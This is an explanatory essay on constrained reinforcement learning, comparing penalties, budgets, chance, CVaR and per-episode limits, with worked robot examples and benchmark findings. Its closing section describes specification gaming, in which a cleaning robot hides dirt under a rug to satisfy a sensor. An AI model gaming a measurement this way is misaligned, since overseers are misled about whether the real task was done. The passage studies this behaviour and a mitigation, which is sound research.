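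Neural networks can't represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy to within an error of ε in every state, the gap is at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. They also acknowledge that most networks in use aren't guaranteed to match every policy this closely, because they output only the mean of a bell curve over actions, and sometimes its variance. A robot with such a network would have trouble passing a pillar on the left in some episodes and on the right in others, because the average of the two steers it into the pillar.

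They tested the theory on a small grid where an agent can reach its goal over a safe bridge or take a shorter path over an unsafe one, which it must avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the exact best policy for each penalty coefficient, the gap effectively vanished. The gap grew as they made the policy's representation of the grid coarser, and with a very coarse representation the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. This setup favours penalties, because an agent that always takes the safe bridge gives up very little when the limit on the unsafe one is 1%.

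The gap can also reappear if the constraint has to hold for a whole range of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, which falls to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Equal values, different behaviour

A zero gap guarantees only the optimal value, but a designer needs a policy that meets the budget. At λ = 4/60, every mixture has a score of 7.67, including "always take the shortcut" with its 60 violating steps. The penalised reward therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the mixture that meets the budget by taking the shortcut five times in twelve. Any other coefficient gives 60 violating steps or none, so no coefficient reliably produces an average of 25.

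Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why such ties are common. A single fixed reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but the best policy within a budget can be one that has to. In that case, even at the right coefficient, the policy the designer wants only ties for best with at least one that the designer doesn't want. He therefore calls it a fallacy to think that knowing the right coefficient is enough. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays the three moves with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but a player who therefore always plays rock will lose once the opponent adjusts.

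The best argument for penalties is that robots usually have more than two routes to choose from. Suppose a third route has 20 violating steps and a reward of 8.5. With any penalty coefficient between 0.0375 and 0.125, the robot always takes it. The best policy under a budget of 25 would take the third route seven times in eight and the shortcut once, for an expected reward of about 8.69. A penalty of 0.08 therefore gives a policy that stays within budget, doesn't randomise and earns only 0.19 less. Real environments offer far more than three ways of behaving, so a tuned penalty will often come close to its target, as it did in Ramirez and colleagues' digit experiment. The ties matter most when the choice is between a few very different kinds of behaviour.

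There are also tasks where no penalty comes close to doing the same job. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), the same four researchers who proved the duality result, describe one in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The agent can easily solve this by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between the two available moves, which makes it spend a third of its time in each place.

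A single reward meant to produce this behaviour could give 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed number of points for each step at a site, with each site having its own number. If both sites are worth less than 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can. That leaves half for the two sites together, so at least one of them gets less than a third. If one site is worth more than both the base and the other site, the agent goes there and never leaves. The coin-tossing policy is optimal only when both sites are worth exactly 1. Every step then earns 1 point, so every policy is optimal and the reward gives the agent no reason to choose the coin-tossing policy over any other.

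Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multipliers part of the state. In training, the agent learns the best behaviour for every setting of the multipliers. In use, each multiplier serves as a record of how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. It rises while the agent is behind on that requirement and falls while the agent is ahead, and the agent switches behaviour accordingly.

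For the two-route robot, suppose the coefficient starts at 0 and changes after each delivery by 0.001 × (violating steps − 25). It then rises by 0.035 after a shortcut and falls by 0.025 after a detour, and the robot takes the shortcut whenever the coefficient is below 4/60. The robot takes the shortcut on the first two deliveries and the detour on the third. After that, it repeats a cycle of twelve deliveries, with five shortcuts and seven detours. Each cycle has 300 violating steps, an average of exactly 25 per delivery, even though the robot never chooses its route at random.

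Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those of the duality theorem, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. The expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size. In a simulation, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The guarantee does not extend to any single episode. The agent must also keep counting its own violating steps after training, which a fixed penalty does not require.

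### When even the values differ

In the two-route example, the policy the designer wants is at least tied for best. Ramirez and colleagues give an example outside reinforcement learning in which no coefficient makes the wanted solution the best one. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. As x grows, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1, so the best x is the one where sin x equals the limit. With a limit of 0.5, that is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.866.

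The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x for a fixed coefficient c:

- If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is 1, the worst possible value.
- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie with a score of 1. The right answer, π/6, has a score of about 1.37.

The points (sin x, cos x) lie on a quarter circle that bulges away from the low values the designer wants, so a straight line moved as far as possible toward those values touches it only at the ends. This creates a duality gap. The best lower bound that any coefficient gives on cos x is 0.5, but the best achievable value is 0.866.

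Choosing between the two ends by coin toss would remove the gap if the limit applied to the average of sin x. Both sin x and cos x would then average 0.5, which is better than 0.866 and equal to the bound. This is why Paternain and colleagues need to let the agent randomise. The example doesn't contradict their theorem, but it shows that a gap may remain when a policy can't mix freely between different kinds of behaviour.

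Designers may also have reasons to forbid randomising. Szepesvári notes that a system that randomises its actions is hard to explain or hold accountable, and gives autonomous driving as an example. But if only non-random policies are allowed, even deciding whether any of them meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

### Whether one reward can express a budget

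Three works consider what constraints imply for the reward hypothesis. They agree that a budget on an expected cost generally can't be turned into a single reward, but they test this in different ways and draw different conclusions.

Maximising a weighted sum of the reward and the costs generally does not solve the constrained problem, whatever the weights, so Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for anyone who starts with constraints. He adds that single-reward methods remain useful, because an algorithm can apply them repeatedly while readjusting the weights.

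He also points out a difference that doesn't involve ties. With a single reward, one policy can be optimal whatever the starting state, but under a constraint the right action in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in another. In his two-state example, the agent earns a credit toward the constraint when it starts on the right, and uses one up when it moves from left to right. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, it should stay there with probability 1/3. If it starts there 80% of the time, it has fewer credits to use and should stay with probability 3/4.

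Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask the stricter question of whether one reward can rank all policies as the designer would. They require this because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They prove that if a single reward based on the current state and action can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards, then some fixed weighting of those rewards can too.

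A budget instead ranks policies that meet the limit by their reward, and places those that exceed it below them, ranked by how small the excess is. For the two-route robot, the ranking improves as the probability of taking the shortcut rises from 0 to 5/12, and any policy beyond that point ranks below every policy within budget. A penalised score changes linearly with that probability, so it can't peak at 5/12. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward reproduces a budget's ranking only in degenerate cases, for instance when every policy already meets the limit.

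Whether a penalty could do the same job depends on the test. Skalse and Abate also note that for any single policy that doesn't randomise, some reward makes it optimal. Someone who already knew which non-random policy they wanted could always write a reward for it, but few people who use reinforcement learning know that in advance.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a single reward can represent such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth concerns how a preference changes when the same step comes before both outcomes.

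Budgets can break the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when the same chance of some third outcome C is mixed into both. Bowling and colleagues show this with four short histories, and the two-route robot is another example. Under a budget of 25, always taking the detour (A) is better than always taking the shortcut (B), which is over budget. Now suppose the detour (C) replaces each option with probability 7/12. The first option is still always the detour, with a reward of 6. The second now takes the shortcut with probability 5/12, which is within budget and earns 7.67 on average, so the preference reverses.

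Szepesvári treats the constrained problem as a legitimate goal and finds the reward hypothesis too narrow. Bowling and colleagues treat the axioms as conditions of rationality, so on their account a constrained objective may not count as a rational goal. They say their result neither simply affirms nor refutes the hypothesis.

Which side is right about a given budget depends on why the limit exists. Suppose the hazard zone is a delicate floor, and a maintenance crew can repair the wear from at most 25 violating steps per delivery. Occasional shortcuts then do no lasting damage, but constant shortcuts ruin the floor. The harm from one shortcut depends on how many others there are, so breaking the independence axiom is reasonable. But if every violating step does the same harm regardless of the others, it makes little sense to reject the shortcut as a regular route and then accept it five times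 in twelve.

### When a penalty is the better specification

If each further violation does a known and roughly constant amount of harm, a penalty equal to that harm is a better specification than a budget. Suppose each violating step does harm worth 0.05 points of reward. A shortcut then does 3 points of harm but earns 4 points more than the detour, so the robot should always take it. A budget of 25 prevents this in seven of every twelve deliveries. If the harm is 0.08 points per step, a shortcut does 4.8 points of harm and the robot should never take it, but the budget still allows it in five of every twelve deliveries. With a penalty equal to the harm, the best policy is to always take the shortcut in the first case and never in the second.

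A well-chosen penalty also responds correctly when the task changes. If the harm from a violating step really is equivalent to losing 0.07 of reward, the robot is right to switch to the shortcut when the shortcut's reward rises from 10 to 12, although the previous section counted this switch against the penalty.

A penalty may also be better when nobody can defend a particular threshold. An agent will use up an arbitrary limit for very little extra reward, whereas under a penalty a violating step is worthwhile only if it adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. The size of the penalty also has to be justified, and for wear on a floor, a repair bill may be enough. For injuries to people, most designers would find it easier to defend a maximum rate than to defend how many delivered parcels make up for one injury.

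A penalty sets how much reward the robot loses for each violating step, while a budget limits the number of violating steps per episode. The table below compares the two-route robot under a penalty of 0.08 per violating step and under a budget of 25 violating steps, for different values of the shortcut.

| Reward for the shortcut | Violating steps with a penalty of 0.08 | Violating steps with a budget of 25 | Implied price per step with the budget |
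|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 25 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 0.067 |
| 12 | 60 | 25 | 0.10 |

With the penalty fixed at 0.08 per violating step, the average number of violating steps jumps from 0 to 60. The budget keeps that average at 25, but the equivalent penalty triples. By duality, each reward has a penalty at which an average of 25 violating steps is one of the best choices.

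## What an average of 25 leaves open, and the stricter alternatives

A budget and its matching penalty both control the expected number of violating steps per episode. One can accept the case for a stated limit and still think this is the wrong quantity to limit.

Two robots can both average 25 violating steps per 1,000-step episode in very different ways. One has exactly 25 in every episode. The other has none in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends the whole fortieth episode inside a hazard zone. Both meet the budget, and if they earn the same reward, they are equally good solutions to the constrained problem.

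### How many bad episodes an average allows

An average does put some limit on bad episodes. Suppose a fraction q of episodes have at least 250 violating steps. Those episodes alone add at least 250q to the average, so if the average is at most 25, q is at most 10%. The general form of this argument is Markov's inequality. For an episode cost C and any positive number a:

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a

The table gives the largest share of episodes that can reach a given count under two budgets.

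| Violating steps in the episode | Largest share with a budget of 25 | Largest share with a budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 5% |
| At least 26 | 96% | 0.19% |
| At least 50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| At least 250 | 10% | 0.02% |
| All 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.005% |

Each of these shares is attainable, so an average by itself can't guarantee anything better. A policy with 26 violating steps in 96% of its episodes and none in the rest averages just under 25, so it complies with the budget even though nearly all of its episodes exceed 25.

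The first row bounds the chance of any violation in an episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive this bound from Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the events are a violation at step 1, a violation at step 2 and so on, and their probabilities add up to the expected number of violating steps, which is the expected episode cost. The bound therefore guarantees some episodes without violations only if the budget is below 1. With a budget of 0.05, at least 95% of episodes have no violations. With a budget of 25, the bound gives no information, because a probability can never exceed 1.

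The guarantee is often much stronger than the designer needs, because violations tend to come in clumps. The two-route robot's shortcut has 60 violating steps, so under a budget of 0.05 it could take the shortcut once in 1,200 deliveries, which makes 99.92% of deliveries clean. A budget of 3 would have been enough to keep 95% clean, but nobody could work that out without knowing how the violations clump.

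Whether the two robots from the start of this section differ in safety depends on how harm adds up. If every violating step wears down a floor by the same amount, the average times the number of episodes gives the expected wear, and the robots are equally bad. If a motor survives a few hot steps but burns out after several hundred, the robot with the occasional terrible episode is worse. If a single violation spoils a whole batch of work, the steady robot is worse, since it spoils every batch and the other spoils one in forty. An average is the right measure for some harms, but a specification of "25 on average" doesn't indicate which of these cases the designer had in mind.

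### How uneven trained agents are

The robot with one terrible episode in forty is an extreme case, but trained agents can be quite uneven. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) show this in *Sauté RL* with a simulated double pendulum. Its physics has no randomness, so episodes differ mainly in where they start. They designed the task so that doing it well raised the safety cost, and set a budget of 40. The cost here is a graded distance rather than a count. Two standard algorithms that constrain the average cost produced agents that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. These agents met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes, and some episodes looked like those of an agent trained without any constraint.

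Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the unevenness on Safety-Gymnasium with the usual budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst. In the Goal task at level 1, the Point robot trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that builds the constraint into each update of the policy, had an average cost of 19. Its worst ten episodes averaged 139. Those ten therefore contributed 13.9 of the 19, or nearly three quarters of all the cost. In the Push task, an agent trained with an adjustable fine had an average of 8 and a worst tenth of 76, so almost all of its cost fell in one episode out of ten. (In these tasks a step can count more than once if the robot breaks several rules at the same time.)

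Their main result is that the worst tenth of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, across nine combinations of algorithm and task. That range overstates the case against averages, because in eight of the nine the agent also exceeded the budget on average. Only the CPO agent met it, and it hardly did the task, with a return of 2.9 where others earned about 25. The Push agent's return was about zero. So the clean cases of agents that were safe on average but unsafe in the tail come from agents that did little of their tasks.

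### Limiting how often an episode goes over

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode exceeds a stated cost. For example:

P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05

A chance constraint could require that at most one episode in twenty has more than 25 violating steps. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, shows how to write this as a budget. The designer adds the running count of violating steps to the state, so that the agent can observe it. A new cost function returns 1 at the end of the episode if the count is above 25, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this cost is the probability of going over 25, so a budget of 0.05 on it is equivalent to the chance constraint.

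The agent needs the running count because the right action can depend on it. A shortcut that adds a violating step is acceptable for a robot that has taken 3 so far, but it would put a robot that has taken 25 over the limit.

The chance constraint doesn't account for how far an episode exceeds the limit, so violating steps after the 26th make no difference to whether it is met. A policy with 25 violating steps in 95% of its episodes and 1,000 in the others satisfies the constraint, although its average is about 74. Because meeting the chance constraint doesn't guarantee meeting the average budget, a designer may want both.

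### Limiting the average of the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of episodes, so it reflects how bad those episodes are. Tetteh and Fleming's "worst tenth" is an estimate of CVaR at 10%. They give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at 10% is 100.

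CVaR is never below the average, so a limit of 25 on CVaR also limits the average to 25. A single episode can still have 60 violating steps, as long as the worst tenth of episodes average no more than 25.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the constrained Markov decision process and simply puts CVaR where the expected cost used to be. Training can't compute CVaR by adding up step costs, however, because which episodes are "the worst" depends on the policy. The usual way around this is a formula that Sootla and colleagues take from earlier work. For a worst fraction α, it is:

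CVaR(C) = the minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α }

The extra variable ν is a threshold. For any fixed ν, the formula requires only an ordinary expected value, the average amount by which episode costs exceed ν. The ν that minimises the formula is the cost that separates the worst fraction of episodes from the rest. An algorithm can therefore adjust the policy, the fine and ν together. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) trains Safety-Gymnasium's Point robot with a CVaR constraint of this type. One of its two constraints is on velocity, which can exceed a limit by a little or a lot. In navigation the constrained variable is only 0 or 1, so CVaR has to be applied to the episode total to separate mild episodes from terrible ones.

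A simpler method changes only how the algorithm adjusts the penalty, basing it on the worst recent episodes (measured by CVaR) instead of the average one. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that this never gives a weaker signal than the average does. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the average is 10 and CVaR is 100. With a budget of 25, an algorithm that uses the average lowers the penalty, while one that uses CVaR raises it.

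### Limiting every episode

The next requirement drops probabilities altogether and demands at most 25 violating steps in every episode, or more exactly with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues enforce it by giving the agent an allowance that runs down:

1. At the start of an episode, the remaining budget is 25, and the agent observes this number along with the rest of the state.
2. Each violating step reduces the remaining budget by 1.
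3. As soon as the number falls below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty on every step in place of its normal reward.

Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected score would stay within the allowance with probability 1, and the best such policy would also be the best policy under the every-episode limit. Training in practice needs a finite penalty. On the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but the number rose again at values of 10,000 and above, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

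The method changes the environment without changing the learning algorithm, so it works with most existing algorithms. The budget can also be adjusted after training. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, then ran them at 40 and 80. These policies kept to the limit better than policies trained only at 60 and run at the same two budgets. This is useful to someone reviewing a system because tightening the limit from 80 to 40 wouldn't require retraining.

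### Limiting every step

A state-wise constraint has to hold at each step. This can be natural for a graded cost such as speed, for instance "never drive faster than 2 metres per second". A hazard indicator is either 0 or 1, so a per-step limit below 1 forbids all violating steps, and a limit of 1 forbids none.

Wachi and colleagues also describe a version with a limit that changes from step to step, and they show that a budget for every episode is a special case of it. In that case, the cost of each step can't exceed the remaining budget. With a budget of 25 and a cost of 1 per violating step, each episode can have at most 25 violating steps.

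These constraints are easy to confuse with a limit on the *expected* cost at each step, which Wachi and colleagues list separately. Like the budget of 25 per episode, an expected cost limit of 0.025 at every step allows the robot that spends one episode in forty inside the hazard, because on any given step it has a 1 in 40 chance of being in that episode.

Algorithms presented as safe during training, not just at the end, mostly use state-wise constraints, often with a mechanism that overrides unsafe actions while the robot runs.

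### What each requirement costs the two-route robot

Under the chance constraint, the two-route robot can take its shortcut of 60 violating steps in 5% of deliveries, for an expected reward of 6 + 4 × 0.05 = 6.20. The CVaR limit caps the average cost of the worst tenth of deliveries at 25. If the robot takes the shortcut with a probability p below 10%, all the shortcuts fall in that tenth, and its average cost is 60p/0.1 = 600p. The limit therefore allows p to be at most 1/24, for an expected reward of about 6.17.

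The last column adds the third route from the discussion of penalties, with a reward of 8.5 and 20 violating steps.

| Requirement | Shortcuts, two routes | Average violating steps, two routes | Best reward, two routes | Best reward, three routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 25 | 41.7% | 25 | 7.67 | 8.69 |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 5% | 3 | 6.20 | 8.58 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% at most 25 | 4.2% | 2.5 | 6.17 | 8.52 |
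| Never above 25 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 8.50 |
| No violating step at all | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

With two routes, replacing the average limit with a limit on every episode reduces reward by 1.67, which is the whole benefit of having a budget. With three routes, it reduces reward by 0.19, because one route earns most of the reward and never exceeds the limit. The reward lost to a stricter constraint depends on whether such an intermediate route exists, which a designer can't determine from the number 25.

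### Long violations that the total hides

Except for the state-wise ones, the constraints so far count steps rather than separate incidents. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that long violations are more harmful than a few occasional ones and less useful for learning, since an agent can find out where a hazard's edge is by crossing it. They compare two paths of similar total cost, one with 8 violating steps in a row and the other with at most 3 in a row.

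Their metric, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), works as follows:

1. For each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of violating steps and divide it by the episode's length.
2. Agents collect episodes in batches between updates. For each batch, keep only the highest value.
3. Split the training run into thirds. Within each third, average the highest of the batch values (the top 10% in the Safety-Gymnasium results).

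An EMCC of 0.5 in a 1,000-step episode corresponds to 500 violating steps in a row. Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, using three training runs each. They also built Circle2D, a small task in which the agent should get as close as it can to the centre of a forbidden circle. Its episodes last up to 50 steps and its limit is 5.

On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and another algorithm, WCSAC, both had violations on 11% of steps over training. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, equivalent to 10 and 25 consecutive violating steps. WCSAC constrains CVaR, here the average total cost in the worst half of outcomes, but this didn't prevent long violations either.

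CPO collected ten episodes per batch on this task and WCSAC collected one. The highest of ten values will usually exceed a single value, so the metric was biased against CPO, which came out ahead anyway. Other comparisons in the study are less reliable. In the Goal task, two algorithms with an adjustable fine, TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, had similar cost rates of 5% and 6%, but their EMCC values in the last third were 0.39 and 0.10. That looks like runs of 390 steps against runs of 100. Some of this gap must come from the metric's bias, because TRPO-Lagrangian was the one that collected ten episodes per batch.

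A low EMCC doesn't show that a policy is safe. On three levels of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden circle, with about 9 violating steps per episode against a limit of 5. Since 9 consecutive steps out of 50 is only 0.18, it had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the later stages of training. After training, on the hardest level, WCSAC had almost no violating steps, while CPO averaged more than 8. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the total cost, and these results support that advice. So far EMCC is only a measurement, though they suggest training agents on it in future work. A designer who cares about long violations could already add a second indicator that returns 1 only after, say, five violating steps in a row, and give it its own small budget.

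### Lowering the budget, or counting something else

Defenders of budgets have an easy reply to most of this, which is to lower the number. Markov's inequality shows how far. For at most 5% of episodes to go above 25, an average of 1.3 is enough. For CVaR, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* gives the bound

CVaR(C) ≤ E[C] / α

where α is the worst fraction. The reason is that the worst tenth of episodes can't contain more violating steps than all the episodes together. An average of 2.5 therefore guarantees that the worst tenth average at most 25.

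When the robot has two routes, it earns 6.17 under either a budget of 2.5 or the CVaR limit, because all its violations are in rare bad episodes. With the third route available, it can earn 8.52 under the CVaR limit but only 6.31 under a budget of 2.5. The third route's 20 violating steps in every delivery were not the problem, but they have the same average as 800 in one delivery out of forty, so a budget low enough to exclude the second pattern also excludes the first.

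Tetteh and Fleming found tasks on which limiting average cost was enough to keep the worst tenth within budget. Besides navigation, they tested four Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a simulated creature has to run, and a step counts as a violation if the creature moves too fast. When they trained agents towards an average below 25, the worst tenth stayed within 25, although they tried this with only one training run per setting. They also built a CVaR-based algorithm and then removed the CVaR part, so that it penalised average cost. On the two tasks where they tried this, the worst tenth stayed within budget in all three runs.

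The other reply is to keep the framework and change the constrained statistic. Sootla and colleagues note that the constraint can use another statistic, such as CVaR, instead of the average, and McMahan rewrites a chance constraint as an ordinary budget with a different indicator. Changing the statistic means accepting that the average number of violating steps may be the wrong thing to limit, but a limit of "at most one episode in twenty above 25" is as easy to review as "25 on average".

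### The price of strictness

Wachi and colleagues observe that requirements that must hold with certainty usually lower the reward, as they did for the two-route robot. Stricter requirements can also be harder to compute and to learn from limited data, and harder for current algorithms to meet.

McMahan reviews how hard it is to find the best policy when the number of states is finite. If the constraint is on an expected cost and the policy may randomise, linear programming finds the best policy efficiently. For the other constraint types, the problem is NP-hard even with randomisation. McMahan contributes an efficient algorithm for approximate solutions, which may exceed the constraint slightly. It is the first such algorithm for chance constraints, which researchers introduced into the field more than a decade earlier.

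A chance constraint is hard to handle when costs can be arbitrary numbers, because the running total can then take an enormous number of values. A count of violating steps with a limit of 25 needs only 27 values, 0 to 25 and "over". Adding this count to the state makes the problem at most 27 times larger, and the chance constraint is then an ordinary budget that linear programming can handle.

The cost in data is more serious. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, ask how many samples from a simulator an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy. They compare two standards. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may miss the limit by a small amount ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not miss it at all. With S states, A actions and a discount factor γ, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are:

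relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

In terms of costs, ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. The relaxed problem is as easy as one with no constraint. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest tasks, so the strict problem is inherently harder.

They call the strict standard "zero constraint violation", which is easy to misread. The term means that the expected cost is truly within the limit, not that violating steps are forbidden. A policy with 25 violating steps per episode can therefore have zero constraint violation under a budget of 25.

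Reducing the budget tenfold can make it much more than ten times as hard to guarantee. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the safest policy has no violations, so that ζ equals the budget, measured as a discounted sum. The strict standard then takes 10,000/ζ² times as many samples as the relaxed one, which is 16 times as many for a budget of 25 and 1,600 times as many for a budget of 2.5. These are worst-case figures, and an easy task may need far fewer samples.

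In experiments with neural networks, the stricter alternatives had mixed results. Sootla and colleagues tested their running allowance in Safety Gym with a budget of 20. Only a few episodes exceeded the budget, while algorithms that constrain the average exceeded it regularly. That comparison is a little unfair to those algorithms, because an agent trained with no constraint already had an average cost of 20, so they had hardly anything to correct. Most episodes under the running allowance earned as much reward as those of an algorithm that constrains the average, though a few earned much less. A CVaR constraint on the worst 1% did fairly well in Safety Gym but still left a significant number of episodes over the limit, and it failed on a simulated robot arm.

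Tetteh and Fleming got worse results in Safety-Gymnasium's cluttered rooms. They tried four kinds of stricter constraint:

- The agent pursues reward only where it predicts that it can still avoid a violation.
- The agent sees its remaining budget, as in Sootla and colleagues' method.
- The fine responds to the worst recent episodes.
- The agent estimates the worst-case future cost of each action and avoids actions where it is high.

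On the level 1 Goal task, all four failed in the same way. As the constraints became stricter, the return fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 violating steps and often rose. A robot that stops pursuing its goal can evidently still spend a long time in a hazard. Each setting had only one training run, but none of the 17 policies measured came close to 25.

Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that the worst tenth of episodes can be safe only if episodes that are both safe and successful are common. In one running task, all 200 test episodes were within budget and the agent still ran well. In the level 1 Button task, only 7% of episodes were within budget, so the worst tenth could not be. They present this as a pattern, not a proven cause, because every task where a method succeeded was a running task and every task where all of them failed was a navigation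 task. They also varied the number of hazards in the Goal task, again with one training run each. The worst tenth was about 397 with sixteen hazards and still about 41 with only one.

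## What the hazard indicator counts and what it misses

Every constraint so far, from the plain average to the limit on each episode, depends on the hazard indicator. If the indicator returns 0 while the robot does something harmful, none of these constraints limits that harm.

### Moving the problem from the reward to the cost

AI alignment researchers try to get agents to behave as their users intend, and one of their main worries is a reward that looks right but produces the wrong behaviour. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward and adds a cost function. Ray and colleagues describe the critique that mistakes in the cost function can also make an agent unsafe, so this approach may be "simply moving the alignment problem around". Much alignment research tries to avoid hand-written safety specifications, such as a hand-written hazard indicator, because they tend to omit some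 unsafe behaviour or encourage harm by accident.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with that research, because they think methods that learn a reward function from human judgements can easily learn a cost function too. Besides their conjecture about reuse across tasks, they conjecture that constraints make safety requirements easier to learn and that agents will meet those requirements more robustly. They test neither these claims nor their supporting argument, which is that algorithms usually need less data when they can exploit a problem's structure, and that dividing instructions into "dos" and "don'ts" provides such structure.

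The reply doesn't refute the critique, since a learned cost function can also be wrong. But moving the problem to the cost function may still make it smaller, because "Do not strike a human" is shorter and easier to check than a full description of good assembly work. This helps only with hazards that somebody thought to list.

### Where the count and the harm come apart

Safety Gym has hazards that don't count. The robot can hit the vase in the level 1 Goal rooms and the pillar in the level 1 Push rooms without adding to the episode cost. Both objects count at level 2 of their tasks. A robot could knock the vase around in every level 1 Goal episode and still have an episode cost of 0. This is a documented setting in the benchmark, but in a real system it would more likely be an oversight.

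A budget can even push an agent towards an unlisted hazard. Suppose the parcel robot has its shortcut (reward 10, 60 violating steps), its detour (reward 6, none) and a new route worth 9 that breaks a vase on every trip. Nobody listed vases as a hazard, so the new route has no violating steps. Without a budget, the robot always takes the shortcut and breaks no vases. With a budget of 25, it does best by taking the shortcut five times in twelve and the vase route the other seven, which gives an expected reward of about 9.42 and an average of exactly 25 violating steps. The budget has cut the average number of violating steps by more than half, but the robot now breaks an average of seven vases in every twelve deliveries.

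For listed hazards, the indicator doesn't measure severity. A robot that hits a pillar at full speed and bounces off after one step adds 1 to the count, while a robot that leans gently against the pillar for ten steps adds 10. The budget therefore allows 25 of these crashes but only two of the gentle contacts. Counting steps also favors speed, because crossing a hazard circle twice as fast halves the count. Moving faster reduces the harm if the circle represents a hot surface, but increases it if the circle represents a walkway with people on it.

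Overlapping hazards create a different incentive. If a single indicator covers all of them, a robot already in a hazard circle can touch a vase without adding to the count. Twenty steps in a circle followed by twenty steps against a vase elsewhere count as 40. If the robot does both at once, they count as 20, although the harm to the floor and the vase is the same. A designer can avoid this by giving each kind of hazard its own budget, but must then justify more limits.

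Irreversible damage is harder to measure by counting steps. A real vase, unlike Safety Gym's blocks, may break at the first touch, which adds only 1 to the count, so a budget of 25 would allow 25 broken vases per episode. The designer could make the indicator return 1 on every step after a breakage until the episode ends. A vase broken at step 100 of 1,000 would then add about 900, but one broken at step 990 would add about 10, so the robot could stay within budget by breaking vases near the end. A separate budget that counts each breakage once avoids both problems.

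Some researchers define safety as reversibility instead and call an agent safe if it can always return to the state it was in. Ray and colleagues reject this as a general definition because it also rules out good actions that can't be undone. A robot that glues two parts together as instructed would count as unsafe.

### Hiding the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example of an agent improving a measurement without improving what it was meant to measure. A cleaning robot moves around a 25-cell grid with dirt in four cells and a disposal bin in another. It can vacuum one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. The true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin, which the robot never observes.

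Osei first compared two hand-written policies in 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt it reached, and the other delivered it. Their average sensor scores were almost the same, 24.0 and 23.9, although they averaged 0 and 3.6 deliveries.

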